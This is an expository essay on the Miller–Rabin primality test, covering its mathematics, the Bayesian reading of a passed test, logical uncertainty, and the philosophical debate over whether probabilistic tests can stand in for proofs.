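# The Miller–Rabin Primality Test as a Model of Rational Belief in Mathematical Facts

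## How does the Miller–Rabin test work, and what does it guarantee?

The Miller–Rabin primality test is an algorithm for deciding whether a large whole number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. It is fast, and the user can make the proven upper limit on its chance of error as low as they like. Gary Miller (1976), in *Riemann's Hypothesis and Tests for Primality*, described a version that used no random choices but relied on an unproved conjecture. Michael Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, dropped the conjecture and used random choices instead. Encryption systems such as RSA need primes hundreds of digits long, and trying every divisor up to the square root would take far too long for numbers of that size.

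The test also raises a question about rational belief. Take a particular odd number n with 300 digits. Either it is prime or it is not, and arithmetic alone settles which: a finite list of divisions would show it, and no experiment comes into it. Yet somebody who has run the test on n, and has not done the divisions, seems entitled to be very confident that n is prime without being certain. The usual way to represent such confidence is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. Here those laws allow only the two extreme values, for a reason that takes two lines:

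1. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
2. If n is prime, its primality follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "n is prime", and therefore 1 = P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(n is prime).

If n is composite (a product of smaller numbers), the same argument applied to "n is composite" gives P(n is prime) = 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this argument to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

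Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that the reasoner it describes is certain of every logical and mathematical truth. The person with the 300-digit number has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. It comes from limited reasoning rather than from missing observations. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. If an unseen coin toss determined the input, thinking will not help and we have to look at the coin. If the program computes whether a distant digit of π is even, we can find the answer by thinking alone. The doubt about n is of this second kind, although the test itself makes random choices.

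### Fermat's test and the numbers that defeat it

The algorithm starts from Fermat's little theorem, which Pierre de Fermat found in the seventeenth century. The notation x ≡ y (mod n) means that x and y leave the same remainder when divided by n. The theorem states that if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) ≡ 1 (mod p). This is true because multiplying each of the numbers 1, 2, …, p − 1 by a only reorders them modulo p, so their product stays the same modulo p. But this also multiplies the product by a^(p−1), which must therefore be 1 modulo p.

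The contrapositive of the theorem gives a test for compositeness. One picks a base a between 1 and n − 1 and computes a^(n−1) modulo n. Any result other than 1 proves that n is composite, though it does not reveal a divisor. The computation is fast even for enormous exponents, because repeated squaring reaches a^1024 in ten multiplications, and one can reduce every intermediate result modulo n. For a 1024-bit number, the calculation takes roughly 1,500 multiplications.

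The converse of Fermat's theorem is false. A composite n can also give the answer 1 for some bases, and a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, give it for every base that shares no factor with n. The smallest, which Miller also uses as the example, is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So if a base a shares no factor with 561, Fermat's theorem implies that a^560 is 1 modulo 3, 11 and 17, and therefore 1 modulo 561. Of the 560 possible bases, 320 pass the Fermat test. The other 240 fail only because they share a factor with 561.

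When a Carmichael number has only large prime factors, repeating Fermat's test with fresh bases barely helps. Rabin gives the example 652,969,351 = 271 × 811 × 2971, which passes the test for about 99.5% of bases. Carmichael numbers are rare, but there are infinitely many of them, which mathematicians proved only in 1994 (Valiant, 2019, *Primality Testing, and Two Non-Crypto Uses for Random Primes*).

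### One round of the test

Miller–Rabin closes this gap by looking at how the power arrives at 1. It uses a second fact about primes, that only 1 and −1 (that is, p − 1) have square 1 modulo a prime p. If x² ≡ 1, then p divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, so x is 1 or −1 modulo p. But if n is odd and has several different prime factors, a number can be 1 modulo some of them and −1 modulo others, and have square 1 modulo n without being 1 or −1 modulo n. Finding such a square root of 1 proves that n is composite.

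One round on an odd number n goes like this:

1. Divide n − 1 by 2 as often as possible, and write n − 1 = 2^s·d with d odd.
2. Choose a base a at random between 1 and n − 1.
3. Compute a^d modulo n. If the result is 1 or −1, n passes the round.
4. Otherwise square the result, and go on squaring, up to s − 1 times in all. If −1 turns up, n passes.
5. If −1 never turns up, n is composite.

The last step covers two cases. Either the full power a^(n−1) is not 1, and n fails Fermat's test, or the chain of squarings reaches 1 from some value other than −1, and that value is a forbidden square root. A base that exposes n in either way is a witness, and a base with which a composite n passes is a liar. (Rabin's own procedure looked for a common divisor at every squaring. In a note added in 1978, Rabin credits Donald Knuth and others with seeing that one can leave those steps out.)

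For n = 561, n − 1 = 560 = 2^4 × 35, so s = 4 and d = 35. Base 2 gives the following chain, shown with each term's remainders modulo the three prime factors of 561.

| Power of 2 | modulo 561 | modulo 3 | modulo 11 | modulo 17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2^35 | 263 | −1 | −1 | 8 |
| 2^70 | 166 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 2^140 | 67 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2^280 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number 67 is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 561, but its square, 4489 = 8 × 561 + 1, leaves remainder 1. So 561 is composite, and base 2 is a witness even though it passes Fermat's test. The right-hand columns show why. The chain starts at −1 modulo 3 and 11, but reaches −1 modulo 17 only two squarings later. A base is a liar only if every column starts at 1 or every column reaches −1 in the same row. Only 10 of the 560 bases for 561 are liars.

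The number 91 = 7 × 13, by contrast, is not a Carmichael number, and only 36 of its 90 bases pass Fermat's test. But half of those 36 also pass Miller–Rabin, so 91 has 18 liars. One of them, 9, is easy to check by hand. Since 9³ = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, we have 9^45 ≡ 1 modulo 91, and d is 45 for this number, so 91 passes at step 3. A fifth of the bases for 91 are liars, against fewer than a fiftieth for 561. So although the Carmichael property makes Fermat's test unreliable, it is a poor guide to how many Miller–Rabin liars a number has.

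### Why at most a quarter of the bases are liars

Rabin proved that for every composite n greater than 4, at least three quarters of the numbers from 1 to n − 1 are witnesses. Schoof (2008), in *Four primality testing algorithms*, gives a shorter proof, which turns the idea of chains in step into a count. Let 2^l be the largest power of 2 that divides p − 1 for every prime factor p of n. A liar has to reach −1 in the same row for every factor, so it must do so early enough for the factor that allows the fewest squarings. It follows that every liar a satisfies a^(2^(l−1)·d) ≡ ±1 (mod n). The number of bases that satisfy this condition is

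2 × the product, over the primes p dividing n, of gcd(p − 1, d)·2^(l−1),

where gcd stands for the greatest common divisor. For 561 and 91 we have l = 1, and the formula counts the liars exactly: 2 × 1 × 5 × 1 = 10 for 561, and 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 for 91.

Bases that share a factor with n are always witnesses, so we can compare this count with the number of bases that share no factor with n. If no prime divides n twice, that number is the product of p − 1 over the primes p that divide n. Each term in the formula is at most half of the corresponding p − 1, and the formula has a 2 at the front, so if n has three different prime factors, the liars' share of these bases is at most 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4.

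With two factors, n = pq, the halving argument only gives 1/2, so the proof needs one more step. For the share to exceed 1/4, both terms would have to be exactly half of p − 1 and q − 1. Then p − 1 and q − 1 would contain the same power of 2, and because d comes from pq − 1, their odd parts would have to divide each other. That would make p equal to q, a contradiction. If a prime divides n more than once, the share shrinks further, except when n = 9, which has two liars, 1 and 8, among its eight bases, or exactly a quarter.

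The 75% lower bound on the share of bases that are witnesses cannot be raised by much, if at all. Among Rabin's examples, the share is 75.13% for the Carmichael number 652,969,351 and 75.07% for 2,000,436,751. Composites with so few witnesses are unusual. In the runs Rabin reports, the first or second base tried was a witness whenever n was composite.

### What a verdict is worth

A verdict of "composite" is always right, barring a slip in the computation, because a witness is proof that the number is composite. The test never rejects a prime, since a prime passes every round with every base, but a verdict of "prime" can be wrong because a composite passes any round whose randomly drawn base is a liar. Stüwe and Eberl (2019), in *Probabilistic Primality Testing*, verified the correctness proof, including this one-sided error, with the proof checker Isabelle. A number that has passed the test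 but has not been proved prime by other means is called a probable prime.

In one of Rabin's experiments, the program reported that 2^400 − 593 is the largest prime below 2^400. The test proved that all the numbers between those two are composite, but its only evidence that 2^400 − 593 is prime was that the number had passed repeated rounds.

A composite passes one round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes k rounds using independent random bases with probability at most 4^−k. This error bound is below one in a billion billion after thirty rounds and equals 2^−100 after fifty. It holds for every composite n, however n was chosen, because the only randomness is in the choice of bases, so no particular n makes the test fail consistently. Using the same few bases every time would remove this guarantee, because all of them might be liars for some composite.

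Rabin states the bound as an error rate for the procedure, which with fifty rounds errs on average at most once in 2^100 applications, even if every application is to the same n. He warns against concluding that an n that passes fifty rounds is prime with probability 1 − 2^−100, which his paper calls "nonsensical since n is either prime or not". The inventor of the randomised test thus accepts the two-line argument from the start. The theorem gives probabilities over the random draws, and deriving a credence about n from it also requires a prior.

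### The version without chance, and the Riemann hypothesis

The test chooses bases at random because we do not know where the witnesses are. If a number is composite, at least three quarters of the bases are witnesses, but the theorem does not identify any of them. Miller's earlier version tries the small bases in order, which works if every composite number has a small witness. Miller had to assume a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis to guarantee this.

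The connection involves squares modulo an odd prime p. Half of the numbers from 1 to p − 1 are remainders of squares on division by p, and half are not. Let χ(a) be 1 if a is a nonzero square modulo p, −1 if it is not a square, and 0 if p divides a. This function repeats with period p and satisfies χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b), which makes it a Dirichlet character. Every Dirichlet character has an L-function, the infinite series χ(1)/1^s + χ(2)/2^s + χ(3)/3^s + …, which one can extend to complex values of s. The generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) asserts that all zeros of these functions with real part between 0 and 1 have real part exactly 1/2. It implies that the first non-square modulo p comes early in the sequence 1, 2, 3, ….

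Early non-squares give early witnesses. Suppose that n has two different prime factors p and q. If p − 1 contains a higher power of 2 than q − 1, any base that is a non-square modulo p throws the two chains out of step, because modulo p it needs more squarings to reach 1 than any base can need modulo q. If the powers are equal, a base that is a square modulo one factor and a non-square modulo the other does the job, and GRH supplies an early one of these too, since the product of the two characters is again a character. (Numbers that a prime divides more than once need a separate argument, which does not use GRH.)

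In 1990 Eric Bach published an explicit bound, from which Schoof derives that, given GRH, an odd n is prime if it passes the test with every base up to 2(ln n)^2. For a 1024-bit number, that means about a million bases. Miller had noted that only the prime bases need to be tried, which reduces the number to about 79,000. With ordinary multiplication, the work of testing every base up to the bound grows as the fifth power of the number of digits, while the work of a single random round grows as the third power.

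For a quarter of a century after Miller, no known test avoided both chance and unproved conjectures while being provably fast on every input. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one, now called AKS after their initials. It uses a version of Fermat's theorem for polynomials whose converse also holds. As Valiant states it, n is prime if and only if (x − a)^n and x^n − a agree modulo n as polynomials, for all a that share no factor with n. The left side has n + 1 terms, far too many to compute, so AKS compares only the remainders after division by a polynomial of much smaller degree, and only for a limited set of values of a. Schoof shows that this still settles whether n is prime. However, AKS is slower than Miller–Rabin. With ordinary multiplication, Schoof's bound on its running time grows as the eighteenth power of the number of digits, and in practice the growth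 is closer to the ninth.

Miller's version of the test was conditional on GRH until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of GRH for Dirichlet L-functions. PrimePages' *Miller's test*, an entry in an online reference on primes, still presents the test as conditional. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compile and that the final theorems depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also reports that Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies each inference, accepted every file on a second pass, and that an independently written kernel checked nearly 1.5 million declarations without finding an error. Five days after the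 announcement, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which six different kernels accepted. Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran separate checks of both proofs.

This is the hypothesis that Miller's test needs, although writers use the names loosely. Miller uses the name Extended Riemann Hypothesis for a statement about the L-functions of Dirichlet characters. Russi (2025), in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis and its Consequences on Primality Tests*, follows Bach's proof step by step and gives the same name to a broader conjecture about Hecke L-functions, which belong to number systems larger than the ordinary whole numbers. Bach worked at that level of generality, and Alpöge's proof does not cover it. But Russi points out that GRH for Dirichlet L-functions is enough for the ordinary whole numbers, where Bach's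 argument uses only the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and of one Dirichlet L-function. Schoof's derivation requires even less, only GRH for quadratic characters, which are built from squares and non-squares. The Lean theorems cover all the cases needed for the ordinary whole numbers, so Miller's version is now unconditional. A number n that passes with every base up to 2(ln n)^2 is prime, and the completed run proves it.

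For a 1024-bit number, such a proof takes about 1,600 times as much work as fifty random rounds, even with prime bases only. Schoof observes that a few rounds are enough for most commercial applications. Someone who stops there has a probable prime, though they could have reached certainty by continuing the same arithmetic for longer.

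## How confident should a passed test make someone that the number is prime?

Suppose someone draws an odd 1024-bit number n at random, and n passes five rounds of the test. Rabin's theorem limits P(passes | composite), the chance over random bases that a composite passes all five rounds, to 4^−5, or 1 in 1,024. P(composite | passes), the credence that n is composite given that it passed, also depends on how rare primes are among the numbers n could have been. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that n is prime with probability at least 99.9%. If somebody ran the test only on composites, every number that passed would be composite, even though very few would pass.

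In *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*, Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988) found that the usual reading of a remark by Donald Knuth confuses the probability that a composite passes the test with the probability that a number that passes is composite. Knuth wrote in his textbook that if someone certified a billion primes with 25 rounds each, the expected number of mistakes would be less than one millionth. The obvious argument for this multiplies a billion by 4^−25. Beauchemin and colleagues accept the conclusion but call the argument fallacious. If a quarter of the bases were liars for every composite, the expected number of mistakes for random odd 1024-bit numbers would be about 350 times higher.

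### Bayes' rule for a random 1024-bit number

According to the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the whole numbers near a large N is prime. For 1024-bit numbers ln N is about 710, and since the even ones are all composite, about one odd number in 355 is prime. Write p for this prior and q for the chance that a random composite of this size passes k rounds. A prime always passes, so Bayes' rule gives

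P(prime | k passes) = p / (p + (1 − p)·q), with q at most 4^−k.

Among 355,000 random odd 1024-bit numbers, about 1,000 are prime and 354,000 are composite. All the primes pass five rounds. If every composite had the largest possible share of liars, about 346 composites would pass too, so 1,000 of the 1,346 numbers that pass would be prime. The posterior after five passes is therefore at least 74%. After ten passes it is at least 99.97%. After four, the same calculation guarantees only 42%, which is too low to show that the number is more likely prime than composite.

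The odds in favour of n being prime start at 1 to 354, and each passed test multiplies them by at least four.

### Where the prior comes from

Before the draw, 1/355 is an ordinary chance. Afterwards, Rabin's complaint applies, because n is one particular number that is either prime or not. The person can still justifiably keep the 1/355 because looking at n has taught them almost nothing relevant. A logically omniscient reasoner could tell from the digits whether n is prime, but a human who reads some 308 digits knows no more about that than before, unless the last digit is a 5. Somebody who made n by multiplying two 512-bit primes should give "n is prime" a credence of 0. The two credences don't conflict, because each describes what the person holding it has been able to work out.

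The same reasoning can apply when nobody drew n at random. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, calls 1/ln N a reasonable guess at the probability that a specific large number N is prime, before any divisibility tests, and compares it with assigning a credence of 1/10 to each possible value of a very distant digit of π. The guess about primes has better support, because mathematicians have proved how frequent primes are but not that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π.

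But a frequency gives a credence only if the reasoner has no information that sets n apart from other numbers of its size. A little computation can provide such information. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, divides by small primes before it runs Miller–Rabin (Einsele and Wunder 2024, *From Worst to Average Case to Incremental Search Bounds*). If n is not divisible by any of the eight odd primes from 3 to 23, the prior rises from 1/355 to about 1/116, and the guaranteed posterior after five passes rises from 74% to 90%. The correct prior for n therefore depends on the computation done so far.

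### Most composites have very few liars

The 74% is a lower bound, and it is extremely loose for random numbers because liars very rarely make up a quarter of a composite's bases. That requires p − 1 to share nearly all its odd factors with n − 1, for every prime p that divides n. Beauchemin and colleagues give 79,003 = 199 × 397 as a bad case. Both 198 and 396 share the factor 99 with 79,002, and 24.8% of the bases are liars. For 42,799 = 127 × 337, the largest shared odd factor is only 21 for both primes, and about 2% of the bases are liars. The only liars for 15,015 = 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 are 1 and n − 1, which are liars for every odd composite.

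Beauchemin and colleagues also show that composites with many liars are easy to factor. When a base passes Fermat's test but fails Miller–Rabin, the forbidden square root of 1, x, that proves n composite also gives a factor, because the greatest common divisor of x + 1 and n is neither 1 nor n. For 561 and base 2, x is 67, and 68 shares the factor 17 with 561. An odd composite that is not a power of a prime has at least as many of these factor-revealing bases as it has liars. So if a thousandth of the bases were liars, trying a few thousand random bases would very probably produce a factor. If the products of two primes used in RSA are as hard to factor as cryptographers believe, they must have very few liars.

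Because composites differ so much, the first pass is by far the most informative. A composite that passes one round is probably one of the unusual ones with many liars, so it is much more likely to pass the next. The chance of passing k rounds is therefore not the small average chance of passing one round raised to the power k. But the limit of 1/4 holds for every composite, so each later round still cuts the chance by at least a factor of four. Beauchemin and colleagues used this to prove that a sufficiently large random number that passes k rounds has less than a 4^−k chance of being composite. Their result justifies Knuth's remark for such numbers, although they could not say how large the numbers must be.

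*Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test* (Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance, 1993) gives explicit figures for a procedure that draws random odd numbers of a given length until one passes a set number of rounds. The chance that it returns a composite is at most 2^−44 for 100-bit numbers and ten rounds, 2^−60 for 300 bits and five rounds, and 2^−75 for 600 bits and a single round. The paper also gives a general bound for one round and numbers of b bits, b²·4^(2−√b), which is 2^−40, or about one in a trillion, for 1024 bits. This bound is loose, since for 600 bits it gives only about 2^−26, compared with the 2^−75 above. *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (Einsele and Paterson, 2023) restates the formulas for several rounds and describes them as still the best available. The last column below shows their values for a random odd 1024-bit number.

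| Rounds passed | Posterior for "prime", using only the 1/4 limit | Chance that n is composite, from Damgård and colleagues' bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | at least 1.1% | below 2^−40 |
| 2 | at least 4.3% | below 2^−70 |
| 5 | at least 74% | below 2^−120 |
| 10 | at least 99.97% | below 2^−175 |

One pass is therefore enough to make someone nearly certain that a random number of this size is prime, although the worst-case calculation gave a probability of about 1% from the same prior.

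The 99.9% from the start of this section is also correct for random odd numbers. Damgård and colleagues showed that the chance of a composite after t passes is at most 4^−t for numbers of 51 bits or more, and Burthe (1996), in *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test*, extended this to every length. The proof needs a good estimate for the first few rounds, which depends on typical composites having few liars. Once the odds on "composite" are down to 4^−r after r rounds, each further round multiplies them by at most 1/4. Einsele and Wunder applied this method to the strong Lucas test, another randomised primality test. Its worst-case error bound is 4/15 per round, excluding products of two primes that differ by 2, and they were the first to show that (4/15)^t also holds for random numbers.

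### Fixed bases and hostile numbers

The figures of Damgård and colleagues need a random n, and even the bound 4^−k needs random bases. Davenport, in *Primality Testing Revisited*, describes what happened when a program did without them. The first release of Axiom, a computer algebra system, tested every number with the same ten bases, the odd primes from 3 to 31. G. Jaeschke then found the 29-digit number

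56,897,193,526,942,024,370,326,972,321 = 137,716,125,329,053 × 413,148,375,987,157,

which passes with all ten. Subtracting 1 from the larger factor gives exactly three times what subtracting 1 from the smaller one gives. Because of this, the number comes close to being a Carmichael number, with only a surplus factor of 3 in the way. All ten bases happen to be perfect cubes modulo the larger prime, which removes that obstacle, so they all pass Fermat's test. The chains modulo the two primes also stay in step. Bases 3 and 31 start at 1, and the other eight reach −1 at the first squaring.

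This composite passes every time with Axiom's bases, even though the error bound would put the chance of a composite passing ten rounds at under one in a million. Only about an eighth of all bases are liars for it, so if the bases were chosen at random, it would pass all ten rounds less than once in a billion runs.

Davenport points out that a suspicious person would have noticed something wrong. For this number, n − 1 is 2^5 times an odd number. If n were prime, about half the bases should need four squarings to reach −1, and only one in eight should start at 1 or reach −1 within one squaring. All ten bases did the latter, which has a probability of less than one in a billion for a prime. The computation also produced four different square roots of −1, and a prime modulus allows only two, so the numbers Axiom had already calculated proved n composite. A prime passes ten rounds with probability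 1, but the full record of these rounds was very unlikely for a prime, so a Bayesian reasoner who has that record should use it.

Davenport added checks for both warning signs to Axiom and made the number of bases grow with the length of n, but he still expected that, for any fixed set of bases, somebody could construct a composite that passes. François Arnault had already built a 46-digit composite that passes with the ten primes from 2 to 29 as bases.

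An adversary may have chosen the number that is supposed to be prime. Einsele and Paterson mention this risk in the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret key over an open line. The average-case figures and the prior of 1/355 are useless there. But if the bases are random and the adversary cannot predict them, any composite still has at most a 4^−k chance of passing k rounds. If the recipient thinks that half of such numbers are composite, five passes raise the credence in "prime" from 50% to at least 99.9%.

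### Evidence without a prior

If the person has no idea where n came from, Beauchemin and colleagues think that no probability of error can be given. They reject even the claim that someone who says "prime" after k passes will be wrong at most once in 4^k times, because the error rate depends on which numbers come up. In their view, one can say only that either n is prime or an event with a probability of at most 4^−k has happened.

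Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, get further by separating evidence from credence. They start from a standard model in which an agent implicitly knows whatever is true in every world the agent considers possible. Such an agent is logically omniscient, so they add algorithmic knowledge, which covers only the statements to which the agent's "knowledge algorithm" answers "Yes". A randomised algorithm's answer can change from run to run, so they fix it by including the sequence of coin tosses in the description of each situation. Probabilities attach only to the tosses. "n is prime" therefore has probability 0 or 1, as Rabin insisted, and a "Yes" has to count as evidence in some way other than by raising that probability.

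Their measure is the weight of evidence, which they take from earlier work by Glenn Shafer and Peter Walley. The weight that a "Yes" gives to "prime" is

P(Yes | prime) / (P(Yes | prime) + P(Yes | composite)).

The weight of evidence does not depend on a prior probability. In the example, Alice runs one round of Rabin's test, with the weaker error bound of 1/2. Because the share of liars varies among composites, a "Yes" gives "prime" a range of possible weights, all at least 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. With the error bound of 1/4, the weight is at least 4/5, and with five independent rounds it is at least 1024/1025. A "No" gives "prime" a weight of 0. More generally, if an algorithm answers "Yes" with probability at least α when a statement is true and at most β when it is false, a "Yes" gives the statement a weight of at least α/(α + β).

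A weight of 4/5 does not mean that Alice should be 80% confident. It would mean that only if her prior were 1/2. With prior p and weight w, the posterior is

w·p / (w·p + (1 − w)(1 − p)).

For w = 4/5 and p = 1/355 this gives 1.1%, the same as the worst-case figure for one round in the table.

Halpern and Pucella suggest that someone without a prior can work backwards from this formula to find how high a prior would have to be for the posterior to be high enough to act on. If α is 0.999 and β is 0.001, for example, a "Yes" raises any prior of at least 0.01 to a posterior above 0.9. For Miller–Rabin, ten passes give a posterior of at least 99% for any prior above about 1 in 10,600, and thirty passes do so for any prior above 1 in 10^16. This largely answers Beauchemin and colleagues' worry. After thirty rounds with random bases, someone who cannot settle on a prior hardly needs one, unless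 they have a specific reason to think n is composite, such as having seen its factors.

### What changes when Alice knows the number

Halpern and Pucella first derive the weight of 2/3 assuming that Alice does not know which number she is testing. The possible worlds then have different values of n, some prime and some composite, and the algorithm's answer helps to tell the two kinds of world apart.

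But people who test a number usually know which number it is. Once Alice knows n, only one possible world is left, the one with that number and its actual arithmetic. "Prime" therefore gets weight 1 if n is prime and 0 if it is composite. The algorithm's answer makes no difference, because the model already treats Alice as knowing whether n is prime.

To fix this, Halpern and Pucella borrow "impossible possible worlds" from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, which are worlds that an agent cannot rule out even though the laws of arithmetic fail in them. For the given n, they include one world in which n is prime and several in which n is composite, each with a particular number of witnesses greater than n/2. At most one of these worlds agrees with arithmetic, but Alice cannot tell which. A "Yes" then again gives "prime" a weight of at least 2/3, and a "No" gives it a weight of 0. If at least three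 quarters of the bases are witnesses in every composite world, a "Yes" again gives "prime" a weight of at least 4/5.

The repair also makes the Bayesian calculation possible. Alice can assign a credence of 1/355 to the world in which n is prime, spread the rest over the worlds in which n is composite, and apply Bayes' rule even though she knows which number n is. The two-line argument for certainty no longer works, because the axioms of arithmetic do not settle whether n is prime in every world she considers.

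The model has no general rule for choosing the worlds. Halpern and Pucella build in the theorem that composites have many witnesses, because Alice knows it, and they say that the set of worlds should change if she knows more about the number of witnesses. A real person also knows other arithmetic, some of it half worked out, and the modeller has to decide which of its consequences must hold in every world. This is manageable for one number and one test, since a world only has to specify whether n is prime and, if not, how many witnesses it has.

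## Is a passed test as good a reason for belief as a proof?

Within half an hour, Rabin's program found a pair of numbers close to 10^123 that he believed were the largest known numbers "asserted to be twin primes", which are primes that differ by 2. The pair is 338 times the product of all the primes below 300, plus 821 and plus 823. Five more hours of searching found no other pair. His only evidence that the two numbers were prime was that both had passed the test, and he writes that a pass is "no proof that n is actually prime".

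Cryptographers don't require a proof before using a number that has passed the test, but mathematicians admit only proven primes to their lists of the largest known primes. The philosopher Fallis (2002) points out in *What Do Mathematicians Want?* that mathematicians still use the test to choose which numbers to try to prove prime. He compares this with medieval courts, where circumstantial evidence could decide whom to try, but a capital conviction needed a confession or two eyewitnesses. Rabin's 2^400 − 593 passed the test, and mathematicians later proved it prime.

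The second stage can require a great deal of computation. In 2021 Ryan Propper and Serge Batalov found that the number written as 8,177,207 ones is a probable prime, the largest known at the time. In 2023 Andreas Enge proved that the number written as 86,453 ones is prime, then the record for elliptic-curve proofs, the fastest general-purpose method in practice. The probable prime has nearly a hundred times as many digits, and Miller's version of the test would need more than twenty trillion prime bases for a number that long.

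Numbers of some special forms are much easier to prove prime. For Mersenne numbers, which have the form 2^p − 1 with p prime, the Lucas test gives a proof with about as much work as one Miller–Rabin round, so these numbers top the lists of largest known primes.

### Fallis's search for a reason

Fallis asks whether any epistemic goal, such as gaining true beliefs or avoiding false ones, explains why mathematicians accept proofs and reject the Miller–Rabin test. Throughout, he considers trial division, which means dividing n by every number up to its square root. This counts as a proof of primality, however tedious, so a good explanation must also account for why mathematicians accept it.

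Fallis argues that the goal of avoiding error gives no reason to prefer trial division to Rabin's test. Trial division takes so many steps that a slip is more likely than in Rabin's test, and extra rounds can make the chance of a composite number passing the test as small as anyone likes. Counting steps overstates the difference, though. If n has only one prime factor below its square root, a single slip makes trial division report "prime" only if it occurs in the division by that factor. A longer run matters mainly because it leaves more time for faults that persist, such as a corrupted digit in the stored copy of n. Fallis's conclusion still holds, because after fifty rounds a composite number has at most a 2^−100 chance of passing. Hardware faults are therefore the bigger worry with either method, and the test gives them far less time to occur.

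Rereading a proof may expose its errors, but even careful readers can miss them. Fallis gives the example of two groups of topologists who claimed contradictory results. Mathematicians went through both proofs carefully and could not find the mistake in either. Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, stood for eleven years. Somebody who doubts a Miller–Rabin verdict of "prime" can also check it, by running more rounds, which would almost certainly expose a composite.

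The wish to understand doesn't explain the practice either, since trial division gives no insight into why n is prime. Fallis finds goals that would explain it, such as never being wrong through bad luck. But he sees no reason to care about avoiding that kind of error in particular, especially if doing so means being wrong more often.

The comparison looks even worse for long proofs. In *Reply to Machover on Conclusiveness*, posted to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Shipman (1997) argued that any theorem whose proof is much more complicated than Rabin's is less certain than the primality of a number that has passed enough rounds. To avoid this conclusion, one must put the chance of having misjudged the long proof below 10^−300, which is about the error bound for 500 rounds. Rabin's theorem could itself be mistaken, but the risk is small. Hurd (2001), in *Verification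 of the Miller-Rabin Probabilistic Primality Test*, checked it with the proof assistant HOL, and Stüwe and Eberl later did the same with Isabelle.

In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a post to the same list, Fallis is inclined to think that results confirmed this way belong in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. But the dispute was largely hypothetical, since Fallis (1998) says in *Probabilistic proofs* that he knew of no journal that had either accepted or rejected such a result.

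### What a reader can check

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, grants Fallis all of this and looks for the missing reason in the fact that mathematics is a shared activity. He calls an argument transferable if a competent reader can become convinced of its conclusion from its steps alone, without trusting the author. (Rabin had used the word at a meeting in 2005 without defining it.) A proof with gaps can still be transferable if experts can see how to fill them.

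Unlike a proof, a report of a Miller–Rabin test depends on something the reader can't check. The author can print n, the bases and every intermediate result, and the reader can check all the arithmetic, but not how the author picked the bases. The composite 91 has 18 liars, which are bases for which it passes the test. A dishonest author could list sixteen of them and report, truthfully, that 91 passed sixteen rounds. With random bases, the chance of 91 passing sixteen rounds is below one in a hundred billion.

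Agreeing on a standard list of bases in advance, say from the digits of π, only partly solves the problem. An author who is free to choose n could search for a composite that passes with all the bases on the list, as Jaeschke did with Axiom's list. Easwaran accepts that a standard list may work when the mathematical problem determines n. But often an author needs only some prime from a large set, and could then pick a composite from the set that passes.

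A certificate of primality has no such weakness. For 97, it can consist of the base 5 and two calculations: 5^48 ≡ −1 and 5^32 ≡ 35 (mod 97). The first gives 5^96 ≡ 1, so the smallest positive exponent for which 5 leaves remainder 1 must divide 96. The two calculations rule out every divisor except 96 itself. The first 96 powers of 5 therefore have 96 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with 97. These must be all the numbers from 1 to 96, so 97 is prime. The certificate is equally good whether someone searched for the base 5, guessed it or copied it. Vaughan Pratt, who programmed Rabin's experiments, had shown in 1975 that every prime n has a short proof of this kind. Finding one can be hard, because it requires the prime factors of n − 1.

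Computer proofs are a borderline case for Easwaran, but they are closer to certificates than to test reports. Nobody will read the longest ones in full, but every reader can run a checker on the same file and inspect any line they distrust, and it doesn't matter how the lines were written. The same contrast appears within the Miller–Rabin test. HOL can run Hurd's verified version and turn a witness into a formal theorem that n is composite, but a series of passes gives no theorem that n is prime.

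### Jackson's reply

In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, Jackson (2009) argues that Easwaran is too strict about how closely a reader must reproduce an argument. Suppose a proof uses the fact that 3/10 < 4/13 without comment. One reader will cross-multiply and another will compare decimals, reaching the same conclusion by different steps. If that is acceptable, it should also be acceptable for a reader to run the test with fresh random bases. He thinks that requiring the text alone to convince the reader would favour deduction from the outset.

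Jackson's model sentence states that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime and invites readers to run Miller–Rabin for as many rounds as they find convincing. The author's own bases are then a piece of history, like a remark that the author first proved a lemma in some other way. (The example is an odd one, because the number is a Mersenne number. For the price of about one round, readers could have a proof.)

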